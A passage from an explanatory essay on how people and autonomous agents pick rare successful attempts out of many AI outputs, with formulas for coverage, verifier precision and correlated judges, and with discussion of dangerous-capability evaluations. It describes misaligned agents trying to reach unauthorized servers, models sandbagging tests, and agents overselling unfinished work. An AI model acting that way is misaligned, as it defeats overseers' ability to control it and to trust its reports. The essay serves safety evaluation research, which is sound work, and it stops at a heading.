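# Human operators and autonomous agents as selectors of rare successful AI attempts

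## Two ways a rare success can become dangerous

A language model given the same task twice will usually produce different outputs. A model that nearly always fails at a task may therefore occasionally succeed, and people who study dangerous AI capabilities have to decide how much to worry about these rare successes. That depends partly on factors outside the model, because someone or something usually has to pick the working output from among the failures. A person who uses an AI system to do harm can do the picking, but an AI system acting on its own, toward goals nobody gave it, has no person to do this for it.

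If a model writes programs for breaking into a certain make of server, and one program in 100 works, a criminal can collect 100 of them, test them on a copy of the server at home, and use the one that works on his real target. He loses only an evening and some computing fees on the 99 failures. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, calculates the cost of such successes. At a dollar per attempt, a 1% success rate means an average of $100 per success. On one of Irregular's own challenges, about a wrongly used cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, which involved moving between machines in a network and exploiting an already public flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at $965 per success. Irregular advises treating such challenges as practically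 solved.

Suppose the same model runs without the criminal, as an agent inside a company's network, with software that lets it use tools and take one action after another. For whatever reason, it has come to seek access to a server it isn't authorized to enter. It can write the same 100 programs, but it has no copy of the server to test them on, and every program it runs against the real server leaves a trace in the logs. If it can't tell which program works, its first choice succeeds one time in 100, the same as if it had written only one. If it can build a copy of the server, it is in the same position as the criminal, and the absence of a human makes no difference. Which case applies to real agents on real tasks is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

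### Terms

An *attempt* is one try by an AI system at a task, from start to final output or action, and the *success rate*, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. *Coverage*, usually called pass@k in technical papers, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which. Coverage can be much higher than the success rate. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, gives the example of a twenty-sided die with one winning face, which has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He objects that this figure makes a die that loses nineteen throws in twenty look excellent. The model in the example, with a 1% success rate, has a coverage of about 63% over 100 independent attempts.

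The *selector* is whoever or whatever decides which attempt to keep or act on. It can be a person, the model, a program, or the outcome itself, as when a server either opens or stays shut. *Self-verification* is a model's or agent's own judgement, with or without tools, of whether its attempt succeeded. Coverage does not take the selector into account, so *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also measures how often the chosen attempt is correct. This rate cannot exceed coverage, and it equals coverage only when the selector finds a correct attempt every time there is one. The difference between the two is the "generation-verification gap".

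*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that some developers' safety frameworks treat deliberate misuse separately from unintentional risk. *Autonomous misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues, without human direction, goals that its developers and users did not intend. The definition includes both developers and users because their intentions can conflict. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, mention a government that wants a model for offensive cyber work that the developer's rules forbid. Misalignment is also not the same as danger, since a disobedient model may be harmless and an obedient one can help a malicious user do harm, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive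 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Three arrangements

For rare successes, who checks the work matters more than where a harmful aim comes from. The labels "misuse" and "misalignment" identify only the source of the aim.

In the simplest arrangement, the model only produces text or code, and a person reads it, tests it and chooses what to keep. The criminal with his 100 programs works this way.

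In a second arrangement, a person runs an agent and checks its reports. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested something similar. Researchers gave harmful instructions to agents operating live phone apps and intercepted only the final action. Four of the five agents completed at least 39 of 50 tasks (78%), while the fifth, GPT-5.4, refused 38 and completed 3. An operator whose agent succeeds 78% of the time hardly needs a selector, so the argument below doesn't apply to tasks of this kind. On harder tasks, the agent's report may be wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but one would also expect success to be rare on such tasks. An operator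 who believes every report in effect lets the agent do the selecting, and he avoids this by checking the result himself, for example by seeing whether the money has arrived.

Finally, an agent may work with no person checking its attempts for it. The misaligned agent in the company network is one example, and some cases of misuse are others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote an example protocol for evaluating autonomous systems (METR, 2024). The protocol explicitly covers a human who steals a model and sets it to work on a harmful task. It also covers agents that get human help by hiring or manipulating people, and such an agent could in principle hire its own checker.

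Richard Ngo takes this overlap further in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. As AI systems become agents, he argues, misusing one will mean telling it to go off and do something by itself, and the result will look much like misalignment "except for the very first bit". He is largely right where selection is concerned, because an absent misuser gives the agent no more help than having no misuser. But the misuser can still come back and look at the results, while a misaligned agent usually has nobody who would do so on its behalf.

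### The argument in premises

The argument for treating the two dangers differently can be pieced together from several works, of which METR's protocol comes closest to stating it directly.

1. Many attempts help only if something recognises the successes among them.
2. People can recognise the successes.
3. Models recognise their own successes poorly.
4. So repetition helps a misuser much more than it helps a misaligned agent.

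Research on repeated sampling supports the first premise well. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage kept rising with the number of attempts and eventually passed 95%, while the usual ways of choosing an answer (taking a majority vote, or letting a second model score the candidates) stopped improving before 100 attempts. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves the general point, using the example of a task in which a hidden parameter determines which action is useful. More sampling makes the useful action more likely to turn up, but a selector with no information about the parameter cannot reliably do better than guessing. Similarly, a complete list of combinations for a lock includes the right one, but it doesn't help someone who may try only one.

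The premise assumes, though, that making an attempt and acting on it are separate steps. An agent that can keep trying directly against a target doesn't need to judge which attempt will work, because the successful one gets in. Irregular notes that a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, in which case an agent could keep trying. Against a closely watched target, one failure may alert the defenders or close the path for good. The argument therefore depends partly on how often agents encounter targets that aren't being watched.

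The second premise assumes that the person either knows enough to judge an output or has some way to test it. This is easy to believe of the criminal, who needed no expertise because he could test outputs on a copy of the server. An untrained person given 100 laboratory protocols may have neither the knowledge nor a way to test them. If experiments showed that novices pick from a model's outputs no better than chance, the premise would be false for those tasks, and the misuser's advantage would be smaller. Redwood describes outputs that look good but are sloppy or incomplete, which is some reason to expect that novices would struggle to pick the good ones.

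The evidence on the third premise is mixed, and most of the disagreement about the argument ought to be about it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) supports the premise in the situation that matters, when a pool of attempts holds few correct answers. The verifier often ranked a wrong answer first, and counting votes made matters worse because a rare answer loses a vote. Asking the model for a yes-or-no judgement of its own work did not consistently close the gap, and neither did any of the other methods the researchers tried. Training a verifier on problems of the same kind was among the few steps that gave repeatable gains. According to the analysis in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an imperfect verifier's wrong acceptances do little harm over a few attempts but limit success over many.

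There are reasons to doubt the premise's assumption that this weakness will outlast better training and better tools. METR (2024), in separate guidelines on drawing out a model's full abilities, classes an agent's failure to check its answer before submitting as "spurious", meaning that a little training or a reminder in the agent's software would fix it. The same guidelines class poor calibration, a bad sense of how likely one is to be right, as a "real" failure with no obvious fix. METR calls all of this informed guesswork, and it dates from the time of GPT-4. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that training teaches the company's reasoning models to recognise their mistakes, but it gives no figure for how often they do. A model also need not be a good judge if it has access to a good test. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* also states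 that a checker that can confirm individual steps supplies the missing signal without any stronger model.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also assumes that success is as rare for the agent as it was for the people who tested the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a misaligned system might use abilities that human testers failed to bring out. In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. An agent's ability to recognise success matters much less at 71% per attempt than at 5%.

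### Many-attempt scores in dangerous-capability evaluations

Evaluators who test for misuse have good reason to allow many attempts, because the attacker they have in mind will also make many attempts and keep the one that works. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on hacking challenges in 2024, it allowed 12 attempts at each, and the model completed 46% of the high-school-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones. In such a test, the evaluator's scoring program picks out the successful attempts, as the attacker would in a real attack. This is a fair substitute as long as the attacker can tell success from failure about as well as the program can.

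For autonomous agents, METR's protocol instead averages over attempts. In its FAQ, METR responds to the objection that a model which can do a dangerous task 10% of the time is already dangerous. It agrees that the step from 0% to 10% should count for more than the step from 70% to 80%. But most of its tasks are routine, and an agent would have to complete dozens of them in a row to gather resources and resist shutdown. At a 10% success rate on each task, an agent would complete twelve in a row about once in a trillion tries. METR also averages because whether a model succeeds "at least once" varies a lot between rounds of testing, which makes it an unreliable threshold.

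METR averages results because it cares about reliability. Its protocol does not mention selection, but the calculation depends on it. An agent that noticed each failure and could repeat the step without penalty would need about ten tries per task, and would finish all twelve in roughly 120. The long chain is a barrier only to an agent that misses its own errors or cannot retry without penalty. METR makes an exception for tasks such as building a bioweapon, where what matters is whether a model can succeed at least once across many parallel attempts. For these it suggests giving the agent ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them between parallel efforts, retries and one big attempt, which would test some of the agent's judgement as well as its luck.

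Scores from the same set of attempts can differ widely. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, had agents try each of 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, an agent running a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks (a pass@8 of 76%) and all eight times on none. An agent running an Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 tasks and all eight times on 6. A misuser who can check the results would prefer the Gemini agent. An unsupervised agent that has to act on one attempt per task would get its ordinary success rate by choosing at random, and its pass@8 rate if it could verify its own attempts perfectly. Many-attempt scores like these don't measure where an agent falls between those two rates, or whether misleading judgement puts it below both.

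Some developers already assess the two dangers differently. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate sections and capability levels for misuse and misalignment. In the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the cyber evaluation is meant to estimate how much the model would cut an attacker's costs. For misalignment, the company tested stealth, where the model solved 1 of 4 challenges, and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances), where it solved 3 of 11. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google judged the later Gemini 3.1 Pro too inconsistent to reach its thresholds for AI research and misalignment, despite some impressive results. That would fit the argument well, but by his account Google gave no details, so its reasoning is hard to assess.

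Evidence of inability carries over from misuse to misalignment more easily than evidence of ability does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, says developers can reuse large parts of their misuse evaluations in arguments about misaligned models. If testers with a scoring program never get a success in 100 attempts, an agent without the program should not be expected to succeed either. A single success in the 100 is strong evidence that the criminal could succeed but weak evidence that the agent would. The paper adds that testers of a possibly misaligned model must also consider scheming and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). If the model sandbags, zero successes would reflect its strategy, and its real success rate could be anything.

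## What repeated attempts are worth with a perfect, weak or absent check

Extra attempts make it more likely that the criminal or the agent has at least one success, but an attempt that looks promising is no more likely to have succeeded.

### Coverage and precision

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. As long as the attempts don't affect one another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

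coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Choosing among the attempts takes a check, meaning anything that passes some and rejects others: a test program, a second model, a person's judgement. The *true acceptance rate*, t, is the share of successful attempts that the check passes. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly passes. A given attempt succeeds and passes with probability pt, and it fails and passes anyway with probability (1 − p)f. *Precision* is the share of passing attempts that are real successes:

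precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The same formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Before the check, the odds on an attempt are p/(1 − p). After it passes, they are

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The ratio t/f therefore determines how much a check improves the odds. A check that passes 45% of successes and 0.5% of failures has the same ratio, and so the same precision, as one that passes 90% and 1%, but it needs about twice as many attempts before it passes one. If t equals f, the check is no better than picking at random, and if t is below f, it is worse. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, k.

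Someone who must finally act on one attempt needs the check to pass something and needs the passing attempt to be real. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the exact probability. Writing s for the share of all attempts that pass, pt + (1 − p)f, it is

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

This holds whether the selector picks at random among the passing attempts or takes the first one that passes, because the first passing attempt in a randomly ordered queue is a random passing attempt. As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches, but never exceeds, precision.

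### One success in a hundred

For the model that succeeds in 1% of attempts, the table gives, with each of four kinds of check, the chance that the attempt finally chosen is a success.

| Check | Precision | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Passes 90% of successes, 40% of failures | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Passes 90% of successes, 1% of failures | 48% | 8% | 41% | 48% |
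| Perfect | 100% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The weak check in the second row passes nine in ten successes and 40% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, about one succeeds and 99 fail, so the selector ends up with about 40 passing attempts, of which on average 0.9 is a real success. With 1,000 attempts, about 405 pass and nine of those are real, so the odds of picking a real success from those that pass are the same as before.

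When successes are rare, precision depends mostly on f, the share of failed attempts that the check accepts. Cutting f from 40% to 1% raises precision from 2.2% to 48%. Reaching 90% would take an f of about 0.1%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most k × f. At f = 1% and ten attempts, that bound is 10 percentage points, but the actual loss in the example is under half a point. Over 100 attempts, the loss is about 19 points. With a single attempt, the greater danger is that the check rejects a good one. In one of the paper's tests, an agent repaired software and the researcher kept only the repairs that a model rated above 50%. With one repair per problem, this lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second repair to fall back on.

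The 90%/40% check is invented, but it isn't unrealistically weak. The same paper reports how eight judge models graded another model's answers to 500 maths problems. On average, the judges passed 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A right answer was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with 2.25 times for the invented check. An agent grading its own work may do better or worse than these judges.

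A weak check still helps a person who also has a better one. The criminal who can test programs on his copy of the server now has 40 to test instead of 100, though the weak check has a one-in-ten chance of discarding any given working program. For an agent that gets a single try at the real server, the weak check raises the chance of success by about one percentage point.

### Running a weak check again

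Running the weak check several times, or running several different weak checks, works well if their errors are independent. Each pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is a real success by 2.25, so six passes multiply them by about 130. An attempt that started at odds of 1 to 99 then ends at 130 to 99, a precision of 57%. Requiring six passes also rejects nearly half of the real successes, but more attempts can make up for that.

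If the check instead makes the same mistake every time it sees a given attempt, rerunning it adds no information and precision stays at 2.2%. Real checks fall between these extremes, and several groups have measured where.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

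effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise this to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed on a pair, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree about some of these sentence pairs, so the judges might do better on tasks with clear answers. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and Kohli again found the equivalent of about two independent judges when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

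The formula reflects a general fact about averages. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states that if each of N votes is right with probability q and the votes have correlation r, the variance of their average is q(1 − q)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r). As N grows, this variance shrinks towards zero if r = 0, but levels off at q(1 − q)r if r is positive.

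Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. If this pattern holds for the kinds of checks agents use, a second opinion from another company's model would be less independent than an agent might hope.

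A majority vote among judges can even lower precision. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, this happens when voting raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate, so that t/f falls. On the 500 maths problems, moving from one judge to a majority of nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 1.05 and true acceptances by 1.03, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers passed with at least six of the eight judges, and a vote only confirms such answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%, which added 4.8 percentage points of success at 64 attempts. Whether voting helps therefore depends on the task, and a user can't tell whether it will help without some answers known to be right.

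A verifier's errors can also correlate across different attempts at the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found this in the judgements of a single verifier, and notes that adding verifiers does not remove it. The cause, according to the paper, may just be that some problems are harder to grade than others. This makes little difference to a selector, because on some tasks most of the wrong attempts will still pass together.

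### Counting votes among the attempts

Majority voting can also replace the check. The selector collects many answers and keeps the most common one, on the theory that correct attempts will agree on one answer while wrong attempts will be spread over many. This takes little effort and works well when the right answer is common.

When the right answer is rare, voting fails, and more attempts make the failure more certain. Suppose the right answer turns up 1% of the time and the most popular wrong answer 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, the right answer gets about one vote and the wrong answer about five, so luck could still reverse the result. In 10,000 attempts, they get about 100 and 500. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, rises from 63% to nearly 100%, but the chance that voting picks the right answer falls to nearly zero.

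To win a vote, the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong one. If the wrong answers were all different, the right answer could win with 1% of the votes. But models tend to give the same wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% figure is probably higher than it would be for open questions, because a multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers to choose from.

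Voting also requires a way to count matching answers. Two working programs may share no lines of code, so they would not count as votes for the same answer.

### Ten steps in a row

Weak checks do more damage on tasks with many steps, such as METR's twelve-step chain. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps. With one try per step, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

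If an agent with a perfect check gets five tries per step, it fails a step only when all five tries fail, which happens about 3% of the time. It completes each step with probability 96.9% and all ten steps with probability 0.969^10, or 73%. An agent without any check has to pick one of its five tries blindly, so its chance of completing all ten steps is still 0.1%.

With a check that passes 90% of correct tries and 40% of incorrect ones, the agent takes the first try that passes and moves on. If half of all tries are correct, 69% of those that pass are correct. Because there is a small chance that none of the five tries passes, the agent completes each step correctly 68.9% of the time, and all ten steps only 2.4% of the time. If the check passed only 1% of incorrect tries, the agent would complete all ten steps 55% of the time.

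Doubling the tries per step to ten raises the figure from 73% to 99% for the agent with the perfect check, and from 2.4% to 2.5% for the agent with the weak check. The weak check almost always passes something within the first few tries, so the agent rarely uses the later ones.

### What the calculations assume

The calculation assumes that each try at a step is independent of earlier tries and has the same p. It also assumes that the check's t and f stay constant, that its errors are independent of each other, and that the agent can repeat a failed try without penalty. Finally, it assumes that if a failed step passes the check, the agent never notices and the whole task fails. An agent that discovers at step six that step three went wrong, and can go back, would do better than 2.4%.

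The results depend most on the assumption that each try is a fresh draw. A 50% success rate may mean that the agent succeeds on half of its tries at every step. It may also mean that the agent always succeeds at half of the steps and never at the rest, in which case retries don't help and even a perfect check leaves it with a 0.1% chance of finishing all ten steps. Or the agent may be able to do all ten steps on half of the targets and none on the others, in which case it finishes 50% of the time without retries.

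Measured success rates vary a lot from problem to problem. In the data behind *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a small Llama model solved maths problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The model actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that if very hard problems are common enough, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls only in proportion to k^(−α). For language models, α is usually below 1. They measured 0.34 for a small Llama model on a set of programming problems. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

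They also show how to avoid most of this effort by trying each problem once, setting aside those solved, and repeating with the rest. On a benchmark of real software bugs, this solved the same number of problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each bug until it was solved. The advantage remains with a noisy check as long as t is larger than f, although the proof counts only real successes that pass and doesn't penalize false ones. An attacker who doesn't care which of many servers he enters can use the same strategy, and so could an agent with several routes to its goal. Either would face the slow curve if it needed one particular server.

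### The 2024 experiments on coverage and selection

*Large Language Monkeys* tested models on five sets of problems: two of maths word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming and one of real software bugs. The researchers drew 10,000 independent samples per problem for the first four sets and 250 for the bugs, where each attempt was a long exchange between a model and its tools. They estimated coverage for a smaller k as the probability that a random subset of k samples contains a correct one, averaged over problems. For a problem with N samples, C of them correct, that probability is 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k).

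On MATH, the harder of the two sets of word problems, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%, under the selection method that improved most. The methods were majority vote, a second model's scores, and a combination of the two.

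When a program could check the answers, the gains from repeated attempts were usable. One model fixed 15.9% of the software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. Five attempts per bug with the same model fixed more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost. Even with a program checking, repetition didn't help every model. On the programming contest, one small model's success rate rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 attempts, but a family of older models solved nothing in 10,000.

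Most of the rare correct answers on the word problems seem to have come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, so a better checker would have had a basis for picking them out. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers to the easier word problems and found over 90% of them sound. Even on problems that the model got right less than a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, and three of the remaining four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. The selection methods date from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how well current models would choose.

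The automatic checks were also imperfect. On 11.3% of the software bugs, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Wrong rejections like these lower t and make extra attempts necessary, but unlike wrong acceptances, they don't limit the success rate that repeated attempts can reach.

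### The accuracy ceiling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied that ceiling directly. Its central result is that a weak model can't match one attempt by a strong model, no matter how many attempts it makes, if its answers that pass the check are right less often than the strong model's single attempts. This follows from the success formula above, because repetition can raise the weak model's chance of success only up to its precision.

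Stroebl and colleagues tested how often this happens with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a modest number of tests, which they used as the check. They judged actual correctness with much more thorough tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks. They took at least 200 samples per task and model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. In one typical error, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

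Weaker models' programs were more likely to be wrong even when they passed the tests. For several models, even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse written, breaking naming and formatting instructions more often, which might help a careful reader spot them.

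Stroebl and colleagues also found that false successes became more common as the number of attempts grew. The formula, in which precision doesn't depend on k, describes a single task with a fixed p, but their model covers a mix of tasks. With values taken from a small Llama model, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 87%) and 42% are hard (p = 13%), and the check passes every success and 25% of failures. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that passes after one rejection and 42% after two. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and most programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong. When false successes do harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if the attempts themselves cost nothing.

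A selector who doesn't know how hard a task is should therefore trust a late pass less than an early one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in maths answers that had passed an automatic verifier. Human experts rechecked these answers and found more false ones among those that had needed more attempts. Judge models that rechecked them underestimated how often the verifier had erred. Both findings matter for dangerous tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because the first answer to pass will usually come after many attempts.

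Stroebl and colleagues experimented only with short programs and human-written tests, which they assumed never reject a correct solution. An agent that has to write its own tests might face a lower ceiling. The ceiling applies to any task where f is above zero, but its height has to be measured case by case.

### Newer work on imperfect checks

The main results of 2024 have held up, and later research has mostly made them more precise. One important addition is that f depends on the model as well as the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured the share of each model's wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the share rose almost in step with ability, because better models make subtler mistakes.

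This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false successes. If, hypothetically, the weak model succeeded 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, their precision would be 88% and 95%. The strong model's precision would be higher because it would produce few failures for the check to pass by mistake. On a task where the strong model succeeded only 1% of the time, precision would be about 3% if f stayed at 31%, compared with 40% if f were 1.5%. GPT-4o's 31% comes from tasks that it mostly solves, so f should be measured on hard tasks rather than assumed to be the same. Still, t and f measured on last year's model are a poor guide to this year's. Raising the pass mark removed the effect for checks that give a score, but that isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test.

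Other work deals with selectors that take the highest-scoring attempt instead of any attempt that passes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With many attempts, average scores stop mattering and the extremes decide. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, success first rises with the number of attempts and then falls, eventually to zero. For bell-shaped scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

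exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

attempts. If right answers average one point higher and the spread of wrong answers is half a point larger, this comes to about seven attempts. With a lead of two points it comes to about 3,000. The formula leaves out how rare right answers are, and a rare right answer has few entries in the contest, so in the cases that matter here the turning point should come earlier.

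A selector can thus do worse with 1,000 attempts than with ten, which one would not expect from majority voting on an easy question or from a fixed pass-or-fail check. Yano and colleagues propose detecting this danger without knowing any right answers, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the curve with the higher average as the right answers. This assumes that the scorer is right on average, but an agent with poor judgement would need to find out whether that is true.

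Most of the other remedies need some known answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that a small trial with known results is enough to set the number of attempts and the strictness of the check almost as well as one could in hindsight. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted examples to expose the errors that judges share. A person can often get such examples by trying a few outputs and seeing what happens, but an unsupervised agent can do so only if it can run the same trials.

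Much of this newer work re-analyses older data, including the samples that *Large Language Monkeys* released in 2024, and the models involved are well behind today's. There is even less evidence on agents. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found no public collection with more than about 25 scored runs of one agent on the same software problem, and it did not carry out the 32,000 runs needed to collect 64 on each of 500 problems. The formulas show which quantities matter for a capable agent making hundreds of attempts at one hard task, but nobody appears to have published their values for that case.

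## What human operators contribute by choosing

A person who picks from a model's attempts is a check like any other, with a true and a false acceptance rate. But people usually contribute several things at once. A criminal with 100 programs to choose from knows which server he wants to enter, has a copy of it to test them on, and has an evening to try them. He may also understand how the programs work.

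Selection always needs knowledge of the goal, since nobody can pick out a success without knowing what would count as one. It also needs either expertise or, as in the criminal's case, a test. Patience limits how many attempts a person will look at, which matters a lot when only one in 100 is any good, but it doesn't help them tell a success from a failure.

An agent working alone already has some of what a human operator contributes. A misaligned agent has its own goal, may know more about the subject than an untrained person, and doesn't get bored, though it can run out of computing time. It is most likely to lack a way to test its attempts, if testing requires a laboratory or machine it can't reach. A human operator's advantage should therefore be largest when the operator can run such a test or has real expertise, and small when the operator has only the patience to read the attempts.

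### An expert who only chooses

Phuong and colleagues (2024), in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, found a way to put a number on an expert's choices. They wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete long, dangerous tasks that it never completed in testing. They first split each task into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state at each one. Where the agent still failed, they turned to a method called "expert best-of-N":

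1. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes N possible actions.
2. The evaluators remove duplicates and sort the rest by the probability the model assigns to them, highest first.
3. An expert reads down the list and takes the first action that he expects to make progress.
4. If that action is item i on the list, the evaluators charge the agent log2(i(i+1)) bits of help.
5. The agent carries out the action, and the procedure starts again with the next one.

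A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula comes from assuming beforehand that the expert will choose item i with probability 1/(i(i+1)). These probabilities add up to 1, because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1) and all but the first term cancel. An event with probability q carries −log2(q) bits, so choosing the first item carries log2(2) = 1 bit, and choosing the tenth carries log2(110), or about 6.8 bits. To estimate the agent's chance of completing the task alone, the evaluators multiply the probabilities for all the steps. The estimate is halved at a step where the expert chooses the first item and divided by 110 where the expert chooses the tenth.

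The expert writes nothing himself, so he helps only by choosing. He relies on his expertise and his knowledge of the goal. He has no test to rely on, because he must judge each action before the agent carries it out.

A later objection is that the number of bits does not correspond to any success rate, because even a trivial step adds one bit. Suppose a task has a single hard step, where the first useful action is tenth on the list, for a total of 6.8 bits. Another task has seven trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, and the expert takes the first item every time. Its total is 7 bits, but the agent would almost always complete it without the expert. Since two tasks with nearly the same total can have very different success rates, no formula can convert the total into a success rate. A different starting assumption could assign fewer bits to trivial steps, but enough of them would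 still add up. The total is a better measure of how far down the lists the expert had to look than of what the agent can do alone.

Choosing after every step also lets the operator keep the progress made so far. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this helps on a task with k milestones, each of which the agent passes with probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts, each at a single milestone, is roughly B × p^k. If the operator saves each intermediate result that works, so that the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k / k!. Both approximations hold only when the chances are small. With four milestones, a 1% chance at each and 100 attempts, an exact calculation gives about one in a million for the agent that starts over and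 1.8% for the one that keeps its progress.

A record of failed tests is less reassuring when an operator chooses among an agent's proposed actions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an evaluation in which an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, this record can guarantee that the chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress (185 with a computer-assisted calculation), but for only 10 if failures erase nothing. The guarantee also assumes that no attempt in real use has a better chance than the attempts in the test. An operator who picks the best of several proposed actions at each step would violate that assumption.

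### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

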